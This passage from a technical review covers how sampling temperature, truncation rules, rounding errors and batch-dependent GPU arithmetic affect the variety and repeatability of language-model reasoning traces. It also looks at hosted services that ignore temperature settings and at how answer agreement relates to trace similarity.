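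Raising the temperature partly reverses this. At T = 1.5, the fully trained model's success rates were less polarised, but its average accuracy was lower. Over temperatures from 0.7 to 1.6, higher settings improved pass@k for larger k, but never to the level of a model made by averaging the weights from an early and a late stage of training. The averaged model was also more accurate in single runs. So no temperature in that range fully restored the variety the late model had lost.

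*From Noise to Diversity* reports a sweep in which temperature helped even less. The sweep used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model for mathematics, with top-p at 0.95 and 16 runs per problem. The problems came from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and AIME24, a set of 30 harder ones.

| Setting | MATH-500, pass@4 | MATH-500, pass@16 | AIME24, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1.0 | 85.1 | 91.8 | 20.0 |
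| T = 1.2 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 23.3 |
| T = 1.5 | 82.3 | 90.4 | 23.3 |
| T = 1.8 | 66.4 | 82.4 | 6.7 |
| T = 2.0 | 45.9 | 68.4 | 6.7 |
| Cooling from 2.0 to 1.0 | 49.1 | 73.6 | 0.0 |
| Random vectors, T = 1.0 | 85.6 | 92.8 | 36.7 |

Pass@16 fell on MATH-500 with each increase in temperature, and rose on AIME24 by 3.3 points, which is one problem. If a higher temperature made the model try more workable approaches, we would expect pass@16 to rise even as single runs became less reliable. The table doesn't include temperatures below 1, so we can't tell from it whether T = 1 is better than a lower temperature such as 0.6.

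The same model's traces already had similar embeddings at T = 1. The experimenters generated 300 traces for each of 64 problems, and the average cosine distance between two traces on the same problem was 0.061 (a similarity of about 0.94). When they grouped the traces automatically, the average distance was 0.018 between groups and 0.053 within a group, so the embeddings showed hardly any sign of separate approaches. However, embeddings can miss a change of method, and the study has no such figures for other temperatures.

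### Why extra randomness is often wasted

Temperature has little effect at steps where the leading options have similar probabilities, as the earlier 60–40 example showed. When the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02, raising T from 1 to 1.5 lowers the chance that two runs agree from 96 percent to 87 percent. Most of the added randomness occurs at steps where one option was nearly certain, and in a mathematical trace these include digits and symbols that have only one right value.

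The errors accumulate over a trace. Suppose a solution contains twenty such steps, each with a 2 percent chance of a wrong token at T = 1, and any wrong token ruins the answer. The solution then succeeds 67 percent of the time. At T = 1.5, the chance of a wrong token at each step rises to 7 percent, and the success rate falls to 24 percent. Real models sometimes correct their errors, so the decline should be less steep, but the calculation shows how a higher temperature can make traces less accurate without producing new approaches.

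Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, looked for the steps where sampling does this damage. They defined the sampling risk of a partial trace x as

risk(x) = R(x) − E[R(x, v)]

Here R(x) is 1 if the model reaches the correct answer by continuing greedily from x, and 0 otherwise. The second term is the average result when the next token v is sampled and everything after it is greedy. A risk near 1 means greedy decoding succeeds but sampling only this token nearly always leads to failure.

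In 100 problems that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved correctly with greedy decoding, sampling was harmful at some of the points where the most probable next token was a whole number. The harm tended to occur where entropy was high. In one problem about sports equipment, the model with greedy decoding wrote that the cleats cost 20 dollars and reached the correct total of 115. When the next token was "30" instead, the model continued with "30 − 20 = 10", a different calculation based on a misreading of the question, and reached 105.

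That example also suggests that the model's answer depended on its trace, since changing one number changed the answer. But it is a single arithmetic problem, and the experimenters were searching for points like this.

Entropy alone doesn't identify the risky steps, because some uncertain choices affect only the wording. Troshin and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the model's internal activations balanced accuracy and variety better than rules that set the temperature from entropy.

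### Changing the ranking of tokens

If a model gives an unproductive opening the highest probability, a higher temperature makes other openings more likely, but it also makes every implausible token more likely at every later step. *From Noise to Diversity* offers a way around this by adding twenty random vectors to the end of the question. These vectors can change the ranking of the tokens. They are drawn anew for each run, with the same average and spread as the model's token embeddings.

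Their influence is greatest at the start. At each step, a transformer distributes attention, a set of weights that sum to one, over all the earlier tokens. If there are L random vectors and n real tokens, the share that goes to the random vectors is

w = L / (L + n·e^g)

where g measures how much more attention the real tokens attract on average. If g is zero and the question has 100 tokens, twenty random vectors receive 17 percent of the attention at the first step. After another 500 tokens they receive 3 percent. In the experiments g tended to rise during a run, which makes the share fall even faster. The opening of a trace can therefore go in a new direction while the later steps stay almost undisturbed.

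Random vectors made unusual first tokens more likely with little loss of accuracy, while raising the temperature reduced accuracy sharply. At T = 2, the first token had a 5 percent probability of falling outside the model's original ten most likely tokens, and accuracy over whole runs was 21 percent. At T = 3, the figures were 29 percent and 1.4 percent. With random vectors at T = 1, they were 22 percent and 73 percent, and ordinary sampling at T = 1 had about the same accuracy. This comparison is somewhat biased against temperature, because the higher temperatures apply to every token of the trace, while the vectors act mainly on the opening.

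Cooling schedules, meant to make the comparison fairer, started at a high temperature and lowered it to 1 over the average length of a solution, which was 547 tokens on MATH-500 and 913 on AIME24. Every schedule did worse than a constant T = 1. The mildest, which began at 2 and fell linearly, reached a pass@16 of 73.6 percent on MATH-500. A constant temperature of 1.8 reached 82.4 percent, even though the schedule was cooler than that after about the first 110 tokens. This suggests that a bad start harms the rest of the trace. But the schedule averaged T = 1.5 over a typical trace, so the result doesn't show what would happen if only the first ten or twenty tokens were sampled at a high temperature.

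Random vectors made the traces more varied. The average cosine distance between traces rose from 0.061 to 0.088, and the distance between groups rose from 0.018 to 0.098, while the distance within groups stayed the same. The traces seem to have separated into clusters instead of spreading out evenly.

The evidence that this variety helps solve problems is mixed. On AIME24, runs with random vectors solved eleven problems at least once, compared with six for ordinary sampling. They gained five problems and lost none, but if each of those five had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way one time in sixteen. A larger test used 32,737 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had solved at most once in four ordinary runs. Eight new runs with random vectors solved 50 percent of these problems at least once, compared with 24 percent for eight new ordinary runs, a gap far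 too large to be chance. However, the experimenters chose these problems because ordinary sampling had mostly failed on them, which favours any alternative. Individual runs with random vectors were also correct more often (17 percent, compared with 6 percent), so part of the gain came from accuracy and not from variety.

Variety in final answers may be a poor measure of variety in reasoning, as one AIME problem shows. The task is to find a list of positive integers that add up to 30, with 9 as the only mode and a median that is a whole number not in the list. The list must have an even length, because the median of an odd-length list is always one of its members. Sixteen ordinary runs gave sixteen different final answers, all wrong, yet six of them began with the same false assumption that the length was odd. Only three considered an even length. With random vectors, eight runs assumed an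 odd length, six considered an even one, and three found the right answer, two of them through partly faulty reasoning.

These results fit the hypothesis that a model has several routes, some of which ordinary sampling rarely reaches. But the random vectors change the model's input, so they may create tendencies that weren't there for the original prompt. We also can't use these results to estimate how often the model would take each route without the vectors.

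Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering*, argue that ordinary sampling often produces nearly identical reasoning, and that measures of wording and meaning may miss differences in reasoning. Their method generates several traces at once and, at intervals, adds a vector to each run's internal activations to push the runs apart. It chooses the vectors by maximising the volumes that different subsets of the activations span. They report more diverse output and higher accuracy than ordinary sampling on mathematical problems, but acknowledge that different activations don't guarantee different reasoning. Because each run depends on the others, the traces also aren't a random sample of what the model would normally do.

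### How truncation limits temperature

Truncation rules limit how much a high temperature can reduce agreement between runs. Top-k is the simplest example. If it keeps twenty tokens, even a very high temperature can only make those twenty equally likely, so two runs will still agree at that step at least 5 percent of the time. In general, if m tokens remain after truncation, the probability of agreement is at least 1/m.

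For min-p, the limit depends on the order of operations. If the cutoff is a fraction a of the top token's probability, a token survives when

z_top − zᵢ ≤ T · ln(1/a)

When a is 0.1, a token's logit must be within 2.3 of the highest logit at T = 1, and within 4.6 at T = 2. Raising the temperature therefore permits more tokens, but only the next most likely ones. If the software truncates before it applies temperature, the margin stays at 2.3, and raising the temperature only makes the probabilities of the same tokens more even.

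Top-p removes far fewer unlikely tokens when temperature is applied first. In the extreme case from earlier, one token has a probability of 0.99 at T = 1 and 50,000 others share the rest. At T = 1, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps only the top token. At T = 1.5, that token's probability falls to 0.37, and top-p must include about 42,000 of the others to reach 0.9. Min-p with a fraction of one tenth would still remove all 50,000. This is probably why Tan and colleagues found that top-p output degraded badly at T = 2 and min-p output didn't.

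Tan and colleagues' own rule, p-less sampling, has no setting to choose. It squares each token's probability after temperature is applied and adds up the results. This sum is the chance that two runs pick the same token, and the rule uses it as a threshold, removing every token whose probability is lower. The threshold is high when the model is confident, which leaves few tokens, and falls as probability spreads out, which leaves more.

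When only two tokens are possible, p-less sampling always picks the more likely one. If their probabilities are p and q, with p larger, the less likely token survives only if q ≥ p² + q². Since p + q = 1, this simplifies to q ≥ p, which is false. So a 60–40 choice becomes a certainty at any finite temperature. A second token can survive if other tokens take up enough of the probability. With probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40 and the remaining 0.15 spread thinly, the threshold is about 0.36, so both leading tokens remain. Traces under p-less sampling should therefore stay close to the greedy trace at many of the points where ordinary runs diverge. Tan and colleagues' repetition score stayed at 0.63 or 0.64 from T = 0.5 to T = 2, which is consistent with this but doesn't test it, because the score doesn't compare runs.

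Text sampled with truncation can be fluent and still contain reasoning errors. In an example from Tan and colleagues, Llama-3-70B produced two fluent traces for the same problem at T = 2, but only one was correct. In the problem, Brian has 20 video games but loses 5 just before a comparison with his friend Bobby, who has 5 fewer than three times as many. The min-p trace said that Brian had started with 25 games and gave Bobby 70. The p-less trace correctly used 15 games for Brian and gave Bobby 40.

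Three studies compared truncation rules on GSM8K, using different models and metrics. Troshin and colleagues generated 25 traces per problem with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a range of temperatures, plotted accuracy against the variety of word sequences in the correct traces, and measured the area under the curve. Tan and colleagues plotted Mistral-7B's accuracy against temperatures from 0.5 to 2 and also measured the area under the curve. Dang and colleagues reported the best pass@4 that Gemma-2-2B reached at any stage of its training.

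| Rule | Accuracy and variety (Troshin and colleagues) | Accuracy across temperatures (Tan and colleagues) | Pass@4 (Dang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Min-p | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Top-k | 0.38 | – | 0.67 |
| p-less | – | 0.56 | – |
| Selective sampling | 0.42 | – | – |

Scores are comparable only within a column. The first two columns favour rules that tolerate very high temperatures, because they combine results over a wide range. Top-p scores poorly in those columns but ties with the others in the third. Troshin and colleagues also note that the established rules mostly lie along the same curve of accuracy against variety, and none is clearly best. The choice of rule seems mainly to affect how high the temperature can go before accuracy suffers. Switching from top-p at a moderate temperature to min-p at a high one adds little variety at a given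 accuracy.

Selective sampling, the exception in the first column, is built on Troshin and colleagues' measure of risk. It decodes greedily where a classifier predicts a high risk from the model's activations, and samples with min-p elsewhere. To train the classifier, they took problems that the model solved with greedy decoding and went through each solution token by token, for up to 300 tokens. At each position they tried several of the most probable next tokens, completed each version greedily, and checked the answers. Selective sampling made little difference below T = 0.5, but at higher temperatures the model kept more of its accuracy for the same variety. A classifier trained on one set of problems also helped on another, though each model needs its own classifier.

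This method preserves the correct answer by removing choices that would change it. Much of the remaining variety could be rewording, since the main score counts word sequences. That suits someone who wants varied and correct solutions, but the method would be a poor way to find out which routes a model takes, because it blocks some of the branches that lead to other answers.

Dang and colleagues also compared truncation rules with an upper limit that none of them came close to, which is to submit the model's most probable answers once each. If a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.5, the right answer with 0.3, and another wrong answer with 0.2, two ordinary runs include the right answer 51 percent of the time, because they often repeat the same mistake. Submitting the two most probable answers would always include it. For Gemma-2-2B, this strategy would have raised pass@4 from 0.67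 to 0.83. Much of the model's apparent lack of ability is therefore due to repetition across runs, which settings that act on one token at a time don't prevent.

### Loops at low temperature

Very low temperatures cause a different problem, in which the model gets stuck repeating a passage. Once it has repeated a passage, it may assign a high probability to repeating it again, and greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the loop continues. If the model has a 5 percent chance at T = 1 of choosing a token that breaks the pattern at the end of each repetition, it will repeat the passage about 20 times on average. The average rises to about 136 at T = 0.6, 362 at T = 0.5, and 130,000 at T = 0.25, so in practice the model continues until it reaches the token limit. This calculation assumes that the chance of breaking the pattern stays constant, but Holtzman and colleagues found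 that each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable.

Looping is most serious in reasoning models because their long traces give them more opportunities to loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis and colleagues (2025) found that open reasoning models often looped at low temperature. Larger models looped less, and small models trained to imitate a larger model looped considerably more than the larger model. Raising the temperature reduced looping, but the traces remained longer than necessary. They conclude that models loop because they have learned some steps imperfectly and fall back on easier ones that make no progress, and that raising the temperature doesn't fix this.

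Loops complicate the relation between temperature and similarity. Two runs stuck in loops are no longer reasoning, but they will look almost identical by any measure of wording if they are in the same loop and may look very different otherwise. A sweep that includes low temperatures should therefore report how many runs reached the token limit without an answer.

### The settings that developers recommend

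Renze and Guven recommended T = 0 for problem solving because it made results easier to reproduce without lowering accuracy. Developers of open reasoning models advise against it. In R1's model card, DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, ideally 0.6, to prevent endless repetition and incoherent text. Alibaba recommends T = 0.6, top-p = 0.95 and top-k = 20 for Qwen3's reasoning mode, and warns users not to decode greedily.

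Developers of earlier chat models gave less guidance. Renze and Guven note that OpenAI set GPT-3.5's default temperature at 0.7 and GPT-4's at 1.0 without explaining either choice. They also note that the GPT-4 technical report describes the temperatures OpenAI used in its evaluations as a "best-guess".

A temperature of 0.6 seems a reasonable compromise because it keeps most of the variety at open choices while making unlikely errors much rarer. At a 60–40 choice, two runs agree 55 percent of the time at T = 0.6, compared with 52 percent at T = 1. If the wrong token at a step has a 2 percent chance at T = 1, its chance falls to about 0.15 percent at T = 0.6, and a solution with twenty such steps succeeds 97 percent of the time instead of 67. But the lower temperature also distorts the results for anyone studying the model's own distribution. A route that begins with a token of probability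 0.02 against a single alternative would appear in one run in 50 at T = 1 but only about one in 650 at T = 0.6, and top-p at 0.95 would remove it.

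## Why runs still differ at temperature zero

A model often writes different traces for the same prompt even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. Computers round numbers as they add them, and the rounding can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks higher.

### How a rounding error changes a trace

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and rounds after every addition. Tokens A and B are the only candidates for the next position, and the logit of each is a sum of three terms.

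| Token | Terms | Exact sum | First two terms added first | Last two terms added first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 | 9.008 | 9.00 | 9.01 |
| B | 9.00 + 0.006 − 0.002 | 9.004 | 9.01 | 9.00 |
| Greedy choice | | A | B | A |

If the computer adds from left to right, it rounds 9.004 down to 9.00 twice and loses both of A's small terms. If it adds the small terms first, they make 0.008, and the total rounds up to 9.01. When the software samples at T = 1, the order hardly matters, because A's probability is 49.75 percent with one order and 50.25 percent with the other. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same half-point difference changes which token it picks. The model then computes every later token from a different text, so the two traces can become very different.

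Real systems keep only a few more digits. Most run language models in BF16, a 16-bit format that stores 7 bits of a number's fraction, compared with 10 in FP16 and 23 in FP32. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring numbers are 0.125 apart in BF16, about 0.016 apart in FP16 and about 0.000002 apart in FP32.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two greedy runs on the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the other, "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64, so greedy decoding picked it instead, which altered the rest of the trace. These percentages imply that the logit of "know" fell by 0.125 relative to the other leading tokens, which matches a single BF16 step.

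Near-ties this close are uncommon at any one step, but a long trace has many steps. If rounding changes the chosen token once in 5,000 steps on average, two 200-token traces are identical 96 percent of the time, but two 10,000-token traces only 14 percent.

### Why the order of addition changes

A graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working at once, but the operations that compute a model's next token normally combine their partial sums in a fixed order, whichever core finishes first. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, disputes the common explanation that runs differ because the cores finish in an unpredictable order. The lab points out that a GPU can multiply the same two matrices a thousand times and get results identical to the last bit.

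The order in which numbers are added depends on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. In a large batch, each core can add up a whole row of numbers. In a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then combines the parts. If a server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same outputs. But users can't control or see other people's requests, so the differences look random to them.

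The lab tested this by generating 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero with Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. Chugh reports on a personal blog that all 1,000 completions had the same first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The runs produced 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times, so two completions picked at random would match less than 8 percent of the time. The eight runs that diverged at token 103 can account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so the other 72 or more must have come from later near-ties.

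To prevent this, the lab wrote batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small GPU program that performs one operation, and these kernels add the terms of each sum in the same order whatever the batch size. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that all 1,000 completions were identical with the new kernels. The lab also released code that runs the smaller Qwen3-8B deterministically (Willison, 2025).

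Adding numbers in a fixed order slows inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports slowdowns of 61.5 percent for the lab's version and 34.35 percent for its own, which LMSYS built into SGLang, an open engine for running models. The SGLang version also works with sampling above temperature zero, so researchers should be able to reproduce a sampled trace exactly by fixing the random seed. Neither version guarantees the same output on a different type of GPU or with a different software release, because either change can alter the order of addition.

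### How much the hardware matters

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by running four open models with greedy decoding in twelve configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Two of the models were reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by training smaller models on the output of R1, and the other two were ordinary chat models. The table gives the results on the 30 problems of AIME'24. The accuracy figures are standard deviations across the twelve configurations, in percentage points. The length figures are standard deviations computed for each problem and then averaged over the problems.

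| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length in tokens, BF16 | Length in tokens, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 0 |

The paper's summary describes the first row as "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a difference of 9,000 tokens. These figures are standard deviations, so the gap between the best and worst configurations must have been larger. A standard deviation of 9.15 points on 30 problems is about what we would see if each answer had an independent 50% chance of being correct. But with only twelve configurations, the estimated standard deviation could easily be off by a fifth.

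The contrast in length between the two kinds of model is partly due to the experiment's token limits, which were 32,768 for the reasoning models and only 2,048 for the chat models. Loops may also contribute. If a model solves a problem in 10,000 tokens in half the configurations and loops until it reaches the 32,768-token limit in the other half, the standard deviation for that problem is nearly 12,000 tokens.

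On MATH500, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied by only 1.04 points in BF16, yet its traces diverged on more than 90 percent of the problems. Accuracy can stay steady despite these differences, partly because gains and losses on 500 problems largely cancel out. In FP32, the traces diverged on only 2.2 percent of the problems, and usually much later in the text. FP16 was less dependable, and in one row of the table the accuracy varied more in FP16 than in BF16.

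These results count somewhat against the hypothesis that a model settles its answer independently of its trace. Rounding errors are tiny, and a model that had already settled its answer should reach it whichever of two nearly tied words it picks. On hard problems, the change of wording often seems to have led this reasoning model to a different result. But some of the failures may only be runs that reached the token limit without an answer, and a total score doesn't distinguish these from runs whose reasoning led to a wrong answer.

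Yuan and colleagues also tested sampling at T = 0.7 with top-p at 0.95. For the same model on AIME'24 in BF16, accuracy averaged over 16 runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six configurations. For averages over 64 runs, it was 0.4 points. If the runs were independent, the standard deviation for single runs would be roughly 7 points based on the 16-run averages and 3 based on the 64-run averages. So a single greedy run on unknown hardware gave no steadier a score than a single sampled run. Higher precision didn't clearly help either. With 64 runs, the average varied more in FP32 than in BF16, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the small number of problems.

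The study attributes the rounding differences to the scheduling of GPU threads. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation and quotes a sentence that appears in the study as an example of it. The measurements hold under either account because the experimenters changed the batch size and hardware directly. They were surprised to find that token probabilities varied more in small batches. They suggest this is because small batches need more sequential steps, which accumulate errors. Another possible reason, on the lab's account, is that software tends to split its sums when batches are small.

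Running a model in FP32 doubles the memory and time it needs. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of the problems diverged. Higher precision makes flips rare even when the hardware changes, while batch-invariant kernels remove the flips caused by server load.

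### Repeated runs on hosted services

Most users send their prompts to a company's servers and can't choose the precision or the batch size. Atil and colleagues, who introduced the total agreement rates, studied this situation in 2024. They asked five models each multiple-choice question ten times at temperature zero, with top-p at 1 and a fixed random seed. The table shows two of their eight tasks, a logic puzzle about the order of three objects and a set of college mathematics questions. Each figure is the percentage of questions on which all ten runs agreed.

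| Model | Logic, answer | Logic, exact text | Mathematics, answer | Mathematics, exact text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.4 | 34.8 | 89.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.6 | 36.8 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 97.2 | 49.6 | 25.0 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.2 | 50.0 | 22.0 | 0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 16.4 | 7.0 | 0 |

GPT-4o changed its wording between runs on most of the logic puzzles but almost never changed its answer. It answered 44 percent of the mathematics questions correctly in every run, 12 percent incorrectly in every run, and the other 44 percent correctly in only some runs. Across all tasks, accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs.

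Agreement was lower for longer responses, as we would expect if each extra token is another chance of a near-tie. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its output was fully repeatable. This fits the later explanation based on batches. But the prompts didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, so the figures don't directly describe reasoning traces, and all five models are now old.

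Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, express the variation that remains at temperature zero as an equivalent temperature, which they call the background temperature. They ran a small open model on 200 questions in a stable environment, at a range of temperatures, and recorded the share of identical answers for each question. They then sent the same questions to GPT-4.1 nano 100 times each at temperature zero and compared the shares. The closest match was at 0.05 with one reference model and 0.10 with another, so they estimated GPT-4.1 nano's background temperature at 0.075. Using 30 of the questions, they estimated 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.015 for Grok 3 mini and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.

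A temperature this low affects little except near-ties, so it is a reasonable stand-in for rounding errors. At T = 0.05, a token whose logit is 0.125 below the top token's is chosen about 8 percent of the time, and one that is 0.5 below is chosen only about once in 22,000 times. But the estimate for GPT-4.1 nano doubles when the reference model changes, and the answers were at most 32 tokens long. In the test on Qwen3-235B, all 1,000 completions were still identical after 102 tokens, so a 32-token test on that prompt would have given a background temperature of zero. The zero for Claude Sonnet 4 is therefore weak evidence of how repeatable a trace of several thousand tokens would be.

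### Does lowering the temperature steady benchmark scores?

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each configuration 30 times, covering twelve models, ten reasoning strategies and six tasks, including arithmetic puzzles, programming and questions that require several documents. A strategy is a procedure built around a model. The simplest asks for an answer directly, and others search through many partial solutions. For three strategies on three tasks, they compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. The middle half of the scores covered about as wide a range at T = 0 as at T = 0.7, and in several cases a wider one.

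They conclude that token sampling can't be the main source of the variation, because the variation persists "even under fully deterministic token selection". The experiment shows what happens when a user requests temperature zero, but it doesn't establish that token selection was deterministic. They used commercial services without fixed seeds, and they list batching and other infrastructure effects as possible causes. Their comparison of strategies used GPT-4.1 nano, which had the highest background temperature of the four models that Messina and Scotta tested.

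Some strategies also add variation of their own or magnify a small change. On the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24, the scores of three search strategies varied less when an exact check replaced the model's own ratings of partial solutions. A single changed token in a rating can presumably change the direction of such a search. Variation in these searches is weak evidence of how a model varies when it writes one continuous trace. The calls to the model were also short, with limits of 200 to 800 tokens in the standard settings.

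A spread of total scores isn't a measure of trace similarity either. Suppose a test has n questions, each marked right or wrong, and the results vary independently between questions. If V is the variance of the total score, expressed as a share of the questions, then the average probability that two runs agree on whether a question is right is

agreement = 1 − 2nV

With 100 questions and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, V is 0.0016 and two runs agree on 68 percent of the questions. Treating the questions as independent is a fair approximation, since Potatmitis and colleagues found that good or bad luck affecting a whole run explained only about 1 percent of the variance in results. Similar spreads at T = 0 and T = 0.7 would therefore mean that runs agreed about equally often on correctness, but would not show how similar their text was. A model could repeat most of its wording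 at T = 0 and reword everything at T = 0.7, with the same spread of scores.

The comparison could also miss moderate effects of temperature, because with 30 runs at each temperature, one standard deviation has to be almost 1.5 times the other for the difference to be statistically significant. The sweep stops at 0.7, so it doesn't cover the model's own distribution at T = 1 or the higher temperatures at which some models' text collapses. The results do support a practical warning, consistent with the hardware study, that setting the temperature to zero on a commercial service won't make a benchmark score repeatable.

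### Services that ignore the temperature setting

On some services the temperature setting has no effect. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, found this when he gave 38 models an exam of 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem came in four versions, with or without an irrelevant passage and with or without a request for an explanation. Every model answered every version in five rounds, at a requested temperature of zero. Akimitsu sent the requests through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes them to the companies that host the models.

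OpenAI's reasoning models, including the whole GPT-5 family, don't support a temperature setting. A direct request that includes one returns an error, but OpenRouter drops the setting without warning, so Akimitsu got a normal answer when he asked GPT-5.5 for a temperature of 1.5. According to DeepSeek's documentation, its hosted reasoning model accepts a temperature but ignores it. DeepSeek's advice to run R1 at about 0.6 therefore only helps people who run the open weights or use a host that applies the setting. OpenRouter did apply the temperature for other models in the exam, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude models with their reasoning mode off.

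Akimitsu scored the consistency of each set of five answers as (5 − a)/5, where a is the number of times the answer changed. The four versions of the exam averaged between 0.86 and 0.88, or about two changes for every three sets. These scores don't measure pairwise agreement. If a counts changes from one answer to the next, a single odd answer lowers the score to 0.8 when it comes last, but to 0.6 when it comes in the middle, because the answer changes twice. In pilot runs, DeepSeek R1's answer changed in about one set in five.

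The averages also mix several kinds of variation. Some models' runs differ because of near-ties under greedy decoding, and others' because of ordinary sampling at an undisclosed temperature. OpenRouter may also send repeated requests to different hosts, which can run the same model at different numerical precision.

Consistent answers weren't necessarily correct. Adding an irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points but barely changed average consistency. Models with no reasoning mode became slightly more consistent, repeating the same wrong answer more often, while models that reason by default became slightly less consistent.

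### What a valid baseline requires

An experiment on temperature needs a baseline at T = 0 with sampling actually switched off. The first step is to confirm that the setting reaches the software that picks the tokens. A request can ignore the setting without returning an error, as the GPT-5.5 request shows. A better check is to send an open-ended prompt many times at zero and at a high temperature, and see whether the outputs differ more at the higher temperature.

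Researchers who run a model themselves can keep its version, the number format, the type and number of GPUs, and the software release the same across runs. They also need batch-invariant kernels, or batches with the same size and contents in every run. FP32 or LayerCast is a good alternative when the runs must use different machines, though a few traces will still diverge.

The baseline also needs testing on outputs as long as those in the experiment, and under varying load if the server is shared. The test should compare exact tokens and record where they first differ, because traces can differ even when their answers or openings match. It should also count the runs that reach the token limit, since greedy decoding makes loops more likely.

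On a commercial service, most of this is impossible. The best substitute is to treat T = 0 as a low temperature of unknown size, generate as many runs there as at every other setting, and report their similarity alongside the rest. If traces at T = 0.7 are no more varied than those at a requested zero, the service may be ignoring the setting, or early near-ties may already have separated the traces at zero. The position of the first difference helps distinguish the two, because a working setting should make traces diverge much earlier at 0.7 than at zero.

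## Whether answers vary when traces vary

Two runs on the same problem can produce similar or different traces, and they can reach the same answer or different ones. Each of these four combinations has more than one possible explanation.

| Traces | Answers | What could produce this |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Same | A fixed route, a strongly favoured route, or an answer that doesn't depend on the trace |
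| Similar | Different | A small slip or change of judgement with large consequences, or an influence that the trace doesn't mention |
| Different | Same | One route in new words, several sound routes, or an answer that doesn't depend on the trace |
| Different | Different | Routes that lead to different answers, or errors at different points |

The similarity measure affects which combination a pair falls into. Suppose one run on the problem about Ana's pens produces the trace "Four pens cost 15 dollars. Ana paid 20 dollars. Her change is 5 dollars." This trace and the correct original share 10 of their 14 distinct words, a Jaccard similarity of 0.71, but reach different answers. The paraphrase has a similarity of only 0.13 to the original but reaches the same answer.

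Runs often differ in wording but reach the same answer, as Atil and colleagues found with GPT-4o on the logic puzzles. But their prompts didn't ask for reasoning, so the result is little evidence of whether different arguments lead to the same answer. Conditional reasoning stability could address that question, but no one has published results for it yet.

### Pairs of runs and the majority answer

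Suppose a model answers a problem ten times, giving "8" in eight runs and "5" in two. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 28 agree on "8" and one agrees on "5", so answer agreement is 29 out of 45, or 0.64. More than a third of the pairs disagree even though the majority answer is clear.

The majority answer is also much more repeatable than the answer from a single run. If the model gives its usual answer 80 percent of the time, two runs disagree 32 percent of the time, but that answer wins an outright majority of ten runs about 97 percent of the time. A system that reports only the majority answer can therefore look stable while its individual runs often disagree. Agreement does not measure accuracy, because an eight-to-two split gives an agreement score of 0.64 whether the eight are right or wrong.

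If answers vary with traces, then among the same ten runs, the 29 pairs with matching answers should have more similar traces than the 16 pairs with different answers. But each of those 16 pairs includes one of the same two traces, so a single odd trace could decide the result, and a convincing test needs many problems.

### Answer agreement and trace similarity across models

Şenol and colleagues tested seven models with RQEval, their framework for evaluating reasoning. The 975 questions came from four benchmarks: GSM8K, the multiple-choice test MMLU, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions with unstated intermediate steps), and a synthetic set of their own. Each model answered each question three times at T = 0.7. They scored answers by pairwise agreement and, separately, traces by BERTScore.

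Across the 28 combinations of model and benchmark, the two scores had a correlation of 0.458, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.65. One score therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variance in the other. The 28 points aren't independent, because they come from the same seven models and four benchmarks, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Accuracy may explain the whole association. Models that answered more questions correctly also had more consistent answers (a correlation of 0.928) and more similar traces (0.573). The three correlations imply that, with accuracy held constant, the correlation between answer agreement and trace similarity is about −0.24, which is indistinguishable from zero with 28 points. The correlation between answer agreement and trace similarity also differs between benchmarks. It is 0.84 on the synthetic set, 0.80 on GSM8K, 0.46 on MMLU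 and −0.18 on StrategyQA, calculated from the seven models' published scores.

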